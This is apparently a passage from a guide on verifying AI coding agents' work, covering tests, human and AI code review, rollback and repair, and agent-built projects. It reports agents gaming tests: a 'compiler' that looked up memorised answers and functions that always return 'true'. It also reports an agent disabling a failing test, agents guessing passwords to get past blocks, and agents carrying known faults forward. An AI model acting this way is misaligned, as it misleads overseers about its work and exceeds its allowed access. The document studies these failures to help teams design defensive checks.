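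Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent pursued the score instead of the user's goal, but this seems too strong. One agent did write a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests. But an agent that honestly builds discounts and tax, and makes a mistake in how they work together, would also widen the gap.

In either case, the wholesaler needs hidden tests that combine features. One such test could enter an order with a discount, two tax rates and a returned item, then check every figure on the invoice. A practical arrangement is to give the agent read-only access to most tests, reserve some combined ones for the gate, and let the agent stop and report a test that looks wrong.

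### When the tests themselves are wrong

A change that passes a project's tests may not be acceptable to the people who run the project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

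The reviewers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. This estimate is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human changes that the projects had already merged. Some of their objections concerned style, which the tests don't measure, but they also found changes that passed the tests despite failing to solve the problem or breaking other code.

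The agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments, which human contributors can usually do. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure may be lower today. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable changes.

Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems from the same benchmark, in which at least six experienced engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems. OpenAI had chosen these problems because its model o3 did not solve them consistently, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed.

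In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test needed a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour the description didn't mention. One description covered a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the fixes for two other errors.

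OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. The true number could be higher, because neither the researcher nor the engineers reviewed the tasks the filter hadn't flagged.

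OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests when its models fail. But some of the flaws it reported make models look better, because the tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named insufficient checking as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents. If agents tend to overlook missing tests, a wholesaler who asks one to review the tests should also compare them with the acceptance criteria.

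Experts had already screened SWE-bench Verified before its release, so a small firm should expect some of its own tests to be wrong. When a test fails and the agent says the test is wrong, someone other than that agent should read the specification. If the specification supports the test, the code has to change. If it contradicts the test, the tester corrects the test and reruns it on the code from before the stage. If it doesn't cover the case, the wholesaler has to decide what the program should do and add a criterion before anyone changes the code or the test.

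## How far human review can go

Suppose the wholesaler's specification requires a 15% discount on the whole invoice, but its contracts with customers exclude delivery charges. The agent follows the specification, and someone works out the tests' expected answers from it too, so every test passes. It takes a person who knows the contracts to see that the requirement is wrong.

A reviewer can also notice a missing rule. If the program shows invoice 1041 at a web address ending in 1041, a customer might be able to read a competitor's invoice by changing the number to 1042. The tests miss this because each one opens the customer's own invoice. Once a reviewer asks who else could open an invoice, the wholesaler can add a criterion and a test. Reviewers can also object to poor design, such as three copies of the discount rule that agree today but will all need editing when the rule changes.

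Open-source maintainers seldom cite a bug when they explain why they rejected an agent's pull request. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) examined 545 rejected pull requests from five coding agents. Maintainers rejected 50 because another solution had replaced them, 8 because they were too large to review, and only 6 mainly because of bugs or broken compatibility. However, 69% of the rejections had no explanation, so bugs may be more common than these numbers suggest.

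### When agents write more than people can read

Finding such problems takes time, and a team with coding agents can quickly produce more code than it can read. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the monthly average rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI explains only part of this increase, since the researchers' main estimate is that adopting and using it raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level.

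The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. Some may have read the code carefully and found nothing to say, but the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

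Review has not declined this much everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI and a smaller share of those that did, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may come mainly from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code.

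### What flat revert rates show

As human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied, the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) also fell slightly. If the new code had been breaking the product constantly, developers would probably have had to undo more of it, so the researchers reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

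Reverts are much weaker evidence about errors that nobody notices. For example, nobody would revert the wholesaler's discount code over a two-cent error they hadn't noticed. Developers can also repair a faulty change instead of undoing it, especially when an agent can write the repair in minutes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers can't tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones, and part of the rise may come from AI tools writing clearer titles. Developers who had just merged AI-authored code opened more bug fixes afterwards, but they also opened more new features, by nearly the same amount.

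In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. The agents' pull requests were about as likely to introduce bugs, or less likely. This offers some further reassurance, but maintainers had accepted all of these changes, and the agents mostly did repetitive, well-defined tasks. A series of features that nobody reviews may turn out worse.

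### Calculating the backlog

A team can estimate in advance how much code it will leave unread. The average developer in the study by He and colleagues changed 5,246 lines a month before the mandate and 12,505 in April 2026. At those rates, a team of five would change about 6,050 lines a week before the mandate and 14,430 after, assuming 4.33 weeks to the month.

If each of the five spends five hours a week on review and can carefully read 300 lines an hour, together they can read 5 × 5 × 300 = 7,500 lines a week. That was enough for the old output, but the new output leaves 6,930 lines unread every week and 69,300 after ten weeks. Even if the agents then stopped, the team would need more than nine weeks to catch up.

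The reading speed is a guess, and it makes a large difference:

| Lines read per hour | Lines the team can read per week | Unread after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,000 | 94,300 |
| 300 | 7,500 | 69,300 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 44,300 |
| 600 | 15,000 | 0 |

At 300 lines an hour, each developer would have to review for 9.6 hours a week to keep up. The figures above may include generated files and other lines that nobody needs to read closely. A team should time its reviews of its own code and exclude such lines.

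A single agent can cause the same problem. The median FeatureArc stage changes 426 lines, which take 85 minutes to read at this speed. If the wholesaler's agent finishes six stages a day, the wholesaler's one programmer has eight and a half hours of reading to do each day.

### Deciding what people read

The simplest solution is to limit the agents' output to what people can review. In the example, the team would accept 7,500 lines a week, 24% more than it wrote before, instead of 138% more. It would give up most of the extra code, although nobody knows how much that code is worth. A limit is easiest to justify when nearly all of the code could do serious harm.

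The team could instead review by risk. To stay within 7,500 lines, it would have to leave almost half of the code unread. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. The wholesaler might require human review for anything that calculates money, sends invoices or controls access to customer data, but not for the layout of the monthly report. Applying this rule to the files a change touches is safer than relying on the agent's description, because a "layout change" may also change how amounts are rounded. Reading a random sample of the changes that skip review would help the team find out what the rule misses.

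People could also read the requirements and tests instead of the code. A 1,500-word specification takes about 15 minutes to read, compared with 85 for the code of a typical stage, and the mistake about delivery charges would be visible in it. Osmani objects that turning a specification into code involves many decisions that no specification captures. A specification detailed enough to settle all of them would be more or less the program itself. This is a good reason not to rely on the specification alone, but most of those decisions matter little. For low-risk stages, reading the criteria and expected answers is probably a better use of an hour than skimming 300 lines of code.

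### What AI reviewers catch

The company with the mandate used AI reviewers to close most of the gap. They covered about 19% of pull requests at first and 84% by the end. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how many bugs such reviewers find. They took 1,000 pull requests, each with a bug that people later confirmed, from 98 open-source projects. Reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge, and the other half were reported afterwards. An AI reviewer received each change without being told that it contained a bug.

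Claude Opus 5 had the best results. Its five most important comments included the known bug in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97 per review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7% overall.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% figure results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it doesn't measure how well people review. The 64.2% figure for the best AI reviewer is more useful because it suggests that an AI reviewer can find many bugs that people miss. The benchmark can't include bugs that nobody has found, and these may be harder for AI reviewers too.

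AI reviewers' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two private codebases at a large company. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, and more required knowledge of the project. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file, which is another reason to keep stages small. Human reviewers were better at finding problems that make code harder to maintain, while AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs.

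The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and each task had only one known bug, so most comments concerned something else. Those comments could have identified other real bugs, expressed matters of taste or been mistaken, and somebody has to read them to find out. Yang and colleagues cite an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones. Pull requests also took longer to close. They also cite a controlled experiment in which AI reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time.

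### Whether an AI reviewer shares the author's blind spots

An AI reviewer, like an AI tester, may misread a requirement in the same way as the agent that wrote the code. Yang and colleagues did not test models on their own code, so their benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens. One of their experiments offers some evidence on whether using a different model would help. They combined three independent reviews of each change, either all from GPT-5.6 Sol or from three different models. Counting only the top five comments, a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs, three reviews by the same model found 60.8%, and three by different models found 59.8%. If each model mostly missed different bugs, the mixed group should have done better. The test isn't decisive, because another agent merged the reviews and may have dropped correct findings.

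What a model reads and does during a review may matter more than which model it is. In one task, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both presented it as working as intended. Across all the models, reviewers opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Running the code accounted for just 8% of their turns.

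For the discount stage, it therefore seems sensible to give the reviewer the specification and the code but not the agent's explanation, and to have it run the twelve-item order. If the result is 10.08 where the specification requires 10.10, the reviewer can catch the error even if it shares the author's blind spots. Asking for a more comprehensive list of problems is another cheap improvement. It raised detection by up to 5.8% for about 10% more money, although it did little for Claude Opus 5.

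Yang and colleagues conclude that working without human review is defensible only for narrow changes with minor consequences. They recommend that a person make the final decision on anything more important.

### The Amazon outages of March 2026

Amazon reportedly responded to a series of outages by adding human review, but the company disputes much of the story. The Financial Times reported four serious incidents on the retail website in one week, including a six-hour failure that locked shoppers out of checkout (Roytburg, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, 2026). A briefing note seen by the newspaper described a "trend of incidents" (Ars Technica, *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*, 2026) and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among several factors. The newspaper also saw a later version without the reference to AI.

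The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a reported Amazon rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the outage to systems that let the engineer's mistake spread too far.

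These accounts conflict less than the headlines do. The note described a trend that Roytburg dates to the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's statement covers the few incidents that the meeting reviewed. An "AI-assisted change" can also include code that a person wrote on an AI tool's advice. The approval rule remains in dispute. Roytburg reports that CNBC saw an internal note in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. That would be a form of risk-based review, and it need not require senior engineers to approve the changes.

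The public evidence does not show that unreviewed AI-written code caused the outages, though Amazon has an obvious interest in playing down the role of its AI tools. The reported rule would also have created a bottleneck. If one of the five team members in the earlier calculation is senior and has five hours a week for review, that person can read only 1,500 of the 14,430 lines.

### Shipping code that nobody has read

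StrongDM, which makes access-management software, did without human code review. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes a three-person team whose two rules bar people from writing code and from reviewing it. StrongDM says people still define what the system should do, which situations it must handle and which constraints matter.

McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, does not claim that agents can be trusted to test themselves. His team found that agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true" to pass a narrow test. The team therefore wrote scenarios that each describe a user's whole task, and often kept them outside the codebase. It uses a language model to estimate how many attempts at each scenario would probably satisfy the user. The team also had agents build imitations of services such as Slack, Okta and Google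 Drive, so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

Testing code against hidden scenarios is a serious alternative to human review as companies practise it. At the company with the mandate, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment. A scenario that runs the program can find faults that such a reviewer would miss, and it can run again after every change. Code that passes these scenarios has been checked, even if nobody has read it, provided the scenarios are independent of the agent that wrote the code.

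That condition is hard to meet when agents build nearly everything. Willison visited StrongDM's AI team in October 2025 and was impressed by the demonstrations, especially the imitation services. But in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026), he asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the code and the tests. If an imitation of Okta misrepresents how the real service removes a user's access, the program can pass every scenario and fail in use. The team reduced this risk by requiring its imitations to work with widely used client libraries that other people had written for the real services.

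A score based on the share of satisfied users also reflects some errors better than others. Nearly every simulated customer would be satisfied with an incorrect bill of 10.08. In access-management software, a single attempt that gives the wrong person access may matter more than a thousand that go well. Billing and access rules therefore need exact checks, even when the average score is high.

McCarthy doesn't report how many defects reached customers or compare his method with ordinary review. Cost is another problem. He suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on tokens for each engineer. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month and says the approach would interest him far less if it really added that much to his budget. By comparison, the developers in the study by He and colleagues spent an average of $856 on Claude Code in April 2026.

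Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that building on unchecked AI-generated code upends how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. If a person approved the code without reading it, an investigator would know who approved it, but the code would be no safer.

### What people learn from reading code

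Osmani argues for review mainly because it does more than catch errors. Reading a colleague's change forces the reviewer to understand it, exposes hidden assumptions and spreads knowledge of the system through the team. He also points out that nobody can write a test for behaviour they haven't thought of. His example is an item on a screen that turns completely transparent when the user drags it, which no ordinary test would look for. StrongDM's scenarios have the same limit, although a model that judges whether a user would be satisfied might notice some of these faults.

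The argument is persuasive for careful reading, but it gives little support to routine approval. Osmani says that engineers have approved code they did not fully understand. A team that approves everything without reading it doesn't find the errors or learn how the code works.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people learn less from code that AI writes for them. Osmani describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers used an unfamiliar library. Those with an AI assistant took about as long as those without one but scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67%. The difference was largest on debugging questions. Anthropic sells coding models, so it had little reason to want this result. Osmani also cites research in which developers who left the coding to AI scored below 40%, while those who used it to ask about concepts scored above 65%.

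The trial tested what people learn about a new library in a single task, not how well they understand a program they have worked on for months. As Osmani describes it, the trial also had no group that carefully reviewed finished AI-written code, so it doesn't show how much understanding review restores. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers who took over code that others had written with AI help found it no harder to extend. People can evidently pick up such code when they have to, at least in programs small enough for an experiment.

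For the wholesaler, it may be enough that one person understands the parts that handle money. A simple check is to have that person predict, from the code alone, what twelve items at 0.99 will cost, and then run the code. Someone who reads the faulty function and predicts 10.10 does not yet understand it.

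## What to do when a stage fails its check

When the twelve-item test returns 10.08, the quickest response is to paste the failure into the agent's session and ask for a correction. This sometimes works, but nobody then knows when the error arose or what else depends on it. A safer procedure has six steps:

1. Stop all work that depends on the failed stage.
2. Run the failing test on the code from before the stage, to learn whether the fault is new.
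3. If the fault is older, find the stage that introduced it.
4. Choose between a repair, a rollback with a fresh attempt, and a repair by a person.
5. Rerun every check, not only the one that failed.
6. Recheck everything that later stages built on the faulty part, including the data it saved.

*HerAgent* (2026) automates something similar for the narrower job of installing what a project needs to run. The system saves a checkpoint after each block of steps. If a block fails, the agent tries a fix and reruns the corrected block from the previous checkpoint, because a fix that works on a half-broken machine may not work on a clean one. If no fix succeeds within a set limit, the system picks an earlier block as the likely cause and restarts from the checkpoint before that block, discarding everything done since.

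### Finding where the error began

The test on the starting code has three possible results. If it passes, the current stage's changes broke something that used to work. If it fails with the same wrong answer, the fault is older than the current stage. If it can't run because the function doesn't exist yet, the current stage introduced the behaviour but never implemented it correctly. Agents in FeatureArc rarely ran this test before dismissing a failure, so the gate should run it automatically.

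To trace an older fault, the team needs a saved copy of the code after each stage. It can test the middle copy first, then the middle of the half that must contain the faulty change, and keep halving until one stage is left. With 16 stages, this takes four tests. Git's `git bisect` command automates the search.

The search finds the stage where the result first went wrong, which isn't always where the fault is. Suppose the discount function mishandles returned goods, but nobody can enter a return until the invoice stage. A test that enters a return would point to the invoice stage, although the faulty line was written two stages earlier. Someone still has to read the code and explain why the answer is wrong before anyone edits the code.

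### How often agents repair a failed stage

FeatureLoop, the benchmark that Feng and colleagues built at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has the most detailed figures on repair. Each task develops one feature of an existing project. In one of them, the agent adds a menu for creating connected shapes to the drawing program Excalidraw, and the user then asks for connectors that follow a shape when someone drags it. The table compares the three ways of delegating that the researchers tried:

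| What the user sends | Tasks completed | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements at once | 40.3% | 6.9 million |
| Requirements one after another | 51.6% | 12.1 million |
| Requirements one after another, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 17.8 million |

After a failed check in the third condition, a separate model described up to two visible problems, such as a command that returned the wrong result. This corresponds to L2 on the scale of delegation. If both permitted corrections failed, the agent still received the next requirement.

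Agents received at least one failure report in 363 of 732 runs, and 27.5% of those runs ended with a working program. In FeatureArc, where agents never learn of their failures, only 2.7% of runs with a failed stage (14 of 525) ended with a working program. The two benchmarks have different tasks and partly different models, but the difference is large enough to suggest that telling agents about failures helps a lot.

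Most individual repairs still failed. Agents fully repaired 95 of 733 failed stages (13.0%) after the first report and 18 of the remaining 638 (2.8%) after the second, or 15.4% of all failed stages.

These rates probably understate how often agents fix a given error, because one unrepaired error can make every later stage fail, and each failure is counted separately. Nearly half of the failed stages came from nine TypeScript tasks, in which agents repaired 14 of 354 (4%). In the other tasks they repaired 26%.

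A repair can also be incomplete or short-lived. When agents fixed a requirement, another was still unmet in 20.9% of cases, and of the working requirements that the researchers rechecked, 11.4% later failed. In the chat program NextChat, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a report, then introduced a crash while working on the second. The crash persisted through the remaining four stages while the agent kept adding profiles, a status display and themes. Grok 4.6 repaired the largest share of failed stages of any model (24.7%) but was the worst at preserving working requirements. GPT-6 Astra repaired 12.1% and preserved all 57 requirements that the researchers could follow.

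Feng and colleagues also read the records of all 263 failed runs. In 75.3% of them, the agent had skipped a relevant check of the route a user would take through the program, or had tested a stand-in instead. One agent tested an internal routine for merging data while the live program still behaved the old way. In 59 runs, the agent kept patching broken code before restoring a version that worked.

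These results support allowing one correction in the same session, and a second only if somebody has learned something new, such as the exact cause. The failures that remain after one attempt are harder than average, so the 2.8% doesn't mean that second attempts are worthless. But a team that allows five or six attempts has little reason to expect much from the later ones. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) also describes how repeated debugging becomes exponentially less effective, and proposes clearing the conversation at a calculated point.

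FeatureLoop doesn't show whether a rollback would have worked better, because its agents kept the same files and conversation throughout each run and nobody restored earlier code.

### Whether to start again from clean code

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *SWE-Residual*. They collected 198 failed attempts that an agent had submitted as complete. Five models then tried the same tasks twice, once from the original starting point and once from the failed attempt. On the 90 tasks in code repositories, the models succeeded 51.1% to 72.2% of the time when they started from the original code, and 13.0% to 33.5% of the time when they started from the failed attempts. Yet the median failed attempt already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

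Every model began without the earlier agent's conversation, so the drop must come from the inherited code. Starting a fresh session therefore doesn't remove the need for clean code. The models could have discarded the inherited changes, but none did. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the changes, ran the project's own tests and submitted without editing any files. It had passed all 11 of the failing tests when it started from the original code.

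The models weren't told that the earlier attempt had failed, whereas a team that found the failure at a gate would tell them. This might improve the results considerably, but in 11 of 30 failed runs that Li and colleagues sampled from GPT-6 Sol, the model identified the defect in the inherited code, tried to repair it and still failed.

The comparison is also biased towards starting again, because the models that started from clean code were not the ones that had failed. A model that retries a task it has just failed may do much worse. In EvoCode-Bench, agents that had failed a first stage succeeded on a separate attempt only 15.0% of the time, about the same as FeatureLoop's repair rate.

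One small experiment did use the same model throughout. In *Returning to Development States*, Graviet and Shah (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five tasks, five times each, with a fixed number of tokens. Fresh attempts solved 17 of 25, while returning to saved points in an earlier attempt solved 6 of 25. Graviet works for Daytona, whose product saved those points, so he had little reason to want this result. But the researchers chose tasks of medium difficulty, on which a second try has a fair chance.

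Overall, the evidence favours redoing the failed stage from scratch over continuing to patch it, particularly if the team also changes something else, such as by using a different model, clarifying the specification or splitting the stage in two.

Restoring the code doesn't undo everything the agent changed. In another test by Graviet and Shah, part of the finished work was in a database that Git did not track. Agents that started with only the saved code changes solved the task in none of five attempts, compared with four of five when they started from a copy of the whole machine. After a bad stage, a database like this may contain wrong amounts, and restoring the old code won't correct them.

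### Choosing who makes the repair

| Option | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent repairs the code | Someone has found the cause and it affects a small part of the program | Copies of the error survive elsewhere |
| Rollback and a fresh attempt | The agent misread the request, or one repair has failed, and little depends on the stage | Good work is lost and the new attempt repeats the error |
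| A person repairs the code | Two separate attempts have failed, the requirement is unclear, or the agent lacks the access it needs | Nobody on the team knows the code well enough |

A repair request should include the failing input, the expected answer and the criterion that answer comes from. *RETRACE* (2026), which studies repairs after failed automatic checks, instructs the agent to confirm the cause before editing, make the smallest complete repair and avoid weakening the checks. "Complete" matters because an agent told only to make the smallest change might just add a special case for the failing input, such as twelve items at 0.99.

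Agents are poor at deciding when to hand over to a person. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave eight models repair tasks and blocked some of the tasks, for example by making the source folder read-only. Where only outside help could remove the obstacle, agents gathered enough evidence to see this in 98.6% of runs, yet in 34.0% they carried on until they ran out of steps. Adding a tool for asking a person to take over reduced that share to 6.7%, but also led to a few requests for help that came too early.

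With an ordinary bug, it is less clear when the agent is stuck, so the team should set the limit itself. The team should also specify what a handover must contain. In the same study, 35.7% of the agents' requests for help only partly described what the agents had done and tested. The person taking over needs to know which test fails, which stage introduced the fault, what each attempt changed and which checks passed afterwards.

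### The discount error after four stages

Suppose the wholesaler finds the discount error after the invoice stage, when the program has been sending invoices for a month. Work on the monthly report stops, and the program stops sending invoices. The twelve-item test gives 10.08 on the code saved after each of the discount, tax and invoice stages. It can't run on the code from the line-item stage, which has no discounts. The discount stage therefore introduced the error. Because the cause is clear and affects one function, the agent should repair that function rather than roll back, which would also discard the tax and invoice stages.

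Every test from all four stages has to run again, including the one that enters an order on the sales screen and reads the invoice. Some old tests may now fail because somebody copied their expected answers from the faulty program. The tester should work those answers out again from the specification.

To decide what to rebuild, the team needs to find the code that calls the discount function and any code that copied its rounding. If the tax function also rounds every line, the agent has to rewrite it too. The invoice layout can stay, and the monthly report can go ahead once the earlier stages pass.

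**Which invoices to correct.** The table shows four invoices from a program that rounds both the discount and the 20% tax on every line. Each entry gives the subtotal, the tax and the total.

| Order | Invoice as sent | Correct invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve lines at 0.99, 15% off | 10.08 + 2.04 = 12.12 | 10.10 + 2.02 = 12.12 |
| One line of twelve items at 0.99, 15% off | 10.10 + 2.02 = 12.12 | 10.10 + 2.02 = 12.12 |
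| Twelve lines at 0.95, 15% off | 9.72 + 1.92 = 11.64 | 9.69 + 1.94 = 11.63 |
| Twelve lines at 0.99, no discount | 11.88 + 2.40 = 14.28 | 11.88 + 2.38 = 14.26 |

The first invoice has the right total but the wrong tax, so comparing totals would miss it. The last has no discount, so a search for discounted orders would miss it. The wholesaler should check a few invoices by hand to make sure the repaired program is right, then recalculate every invoice with more than one line and compare all three figures.

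An accountant should decide how to correct the invoices, since tax rules may require a credit note or a replacement rather than an edited record. Restoring last month's database would remove the wrong amounts, but it would also delete a month of real orders.

### When several agents work at once

When several agents write code, a change can pass its tests and still fail once it is merged with the others. Suppose one agent limits discounts to 20% on the sales screen while another lets customers upload orders as a file. Each change works alone, but after both are merged, a customer who uploads an order can get any discount.

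Many teams use a merge queue to test changes together. The queue takes pull requests in order and tests each one on top of the shared code plus everything ahead of it. If one fails, the queue removes it and retests those behind it, because they may have relied on it. The queue only catches combinations that break an existing test, so it would miss the problem with discounts on uploaded orders unless somebody had written a test for them.

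For *BulkPR-Bench* (2027), Xiong, Zhao and colleagues at Baidu wrote 581 pull requests for 18 real projects. Some conflicted, some depended on each other, and some should never be merged. In each project, the public tests could not detect between 12% and 42% of these relations. A simple queue that merged whatever passed those tests did not produce a fully safe result in any project.

Asking agents to manage the whole queue didn't solve the problem. In 324 runs, six models chose which pull requests to merge and in what order. They merged an unsafe combination in 69.8% of runs and merged nothing in another 18.2%. Only 8 runs ended with exactly the largest safe set. The researchers designed the pull requests to interact, and real queues probably contain fewer such interactions, so these rates don't predict how often an ordinary queue goes wrong.

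Missing information seems to cause much of the difficulty. When Xiong and colleagues gave the models a correct list of the relations, the models' scores on related pull requests rose by 22 to 50 points. A team can write part of such a list by recording which functions and rules each stage relies on. If the discount stage fails, the team can use the list to see which agents have to stop. One agent or person should then be responsible for the repair, to avoid the pile-up that Cursor's agents caused.

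### How gates stop working

A gate can gradually lose its value even while everyone follows the procedure. One cause is unreliable tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the code, such as a slow network. If a project has 200 tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, about 18% of all runs will have a false failure. People soon learn to rerun the tests when they fail. But if a real fault appears only half the time, a rule that accepts any pass within three tries will let it through 87.5% of the time.

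A better response is to run the suspect test perhaps 20 times each on the new code and the starting code. If it fails much more often on the new code, the fault is probably real. If it fails equally often on both, the stage didn't make the problem worse, and someone should repair the test or find the older fault.

Another cause is that an agent or a person weakens a test to let work through. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.5 Flash could not edit a read-only file, so it disabled the failing test. A tool for asking a person to take over reduced the share of runs with such workarounds, which also included guessing passwords, from 3.89% to 0.68%. People under pressure to release may also weaken tests, for example by allowing a five-cent difference in every billing test. The gate should use a copy of the tests that the coding agent can't edit, and any change to an existing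 test should go through its own pull request that cites the criterion justifying the change.

It is sometimes reasonable to make an exception and let a stage through with a known fault. The wholesaler might accept a misplaced logo on the invoice to bill customers on time. But the team may never go back to fix the fault. In 140 of the 263 failed runs in FeatureLoop, the agent carried a known problem forward. For each exception, the team should record the fault, the person responsible and an expiry date, after which the gate blocks the next stage again. If the team keeps extending the date, it should either change the requirement openly or stop adding features until someone has fixed the fault.

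## How three large agent-written projects were checked

One person can check the billing program by hand, but three accounts from 2026 describe projects far too large for that. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* covers a compiler for the programming language C. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* explains how agents translated Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Lopopolo's *Harness engineering* describes a product at OpenAI for which people wrote none of the code.

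Each of these builders works for the company whose model wrote the code. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and Lopopolo is an engineer at OpenAI. The figures come from these companies unless stated otherwise.

| | C compiler | Bun port | OpenAI product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines | 535,496 lines of Zig, translated into Rust | About 1 million lines |
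| Time | Two weeks | 11 days until the merge | Five months |
| People | One researcher | One engineer | Three engineers, later seven |
| Cost of the model | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | Not given |
| Main checks | Public compiler tests, the established compiler GCC, and real programs | Bun's existing tests | Agents' tests and reviews, trials of the running program, and reports from users |

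### A compiler checked against another compiler

Carlini set 16 Claude agents to write a Rust-based C compiler that could compile Linux. The agents had no internet access, and no one told them what to do next. Each agent reserved a task by writing a text file, finished the task, merged its changes and started again in a fresh session. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because agents given a faulty test will solve the wrong problem.

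At first this worked well because the public test suites contain many separate tests, so each agent could pick a different failing one. But the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) is a single large program, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini got the agents working on different bugs by using GCC for comparison. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the selected files. If it failed, the test program could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. Repeatedly halving the selection, as in the search for a faulty stage, quickly finds a single bad file.

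Halving doesn't work if two files fail only when the agents' compiler compiles both, because each half passes when the two files land in different halves. The project also needed delta debugging, which removes files from a failing combination until only those that cause the failure remain.

GCC was useful because nobody had to write down what each kernel file should do. The kernel was known to work when GCC compiled it, so a failure had to come from the new compiler.

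Near the end of the project, agents frequently broke existing functions when they added new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration, which runs checks automatically on every change, and with stricter rules to block commits that broke working code. He doesn't say why the problem appeared, but running only some of the tests may have contributed. To save time, agents could run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could recognise a regression within it. However, if an edit breaks just one test, an agent with a 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing it. With 16 independent samples, there is an 81% chance that at least one agent has the test, but probably not the agent that made the edit.

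The new checks could block bad commits, but they didn't make the agents better at extending the program. Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking older functions. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Claude Opus 4.6. Regressions were fairly rare in FeatureArc, but its features have at most ten stages. Regressions may be a much bigger problem in a program of 100,000 lines, although the compiler is only one project.

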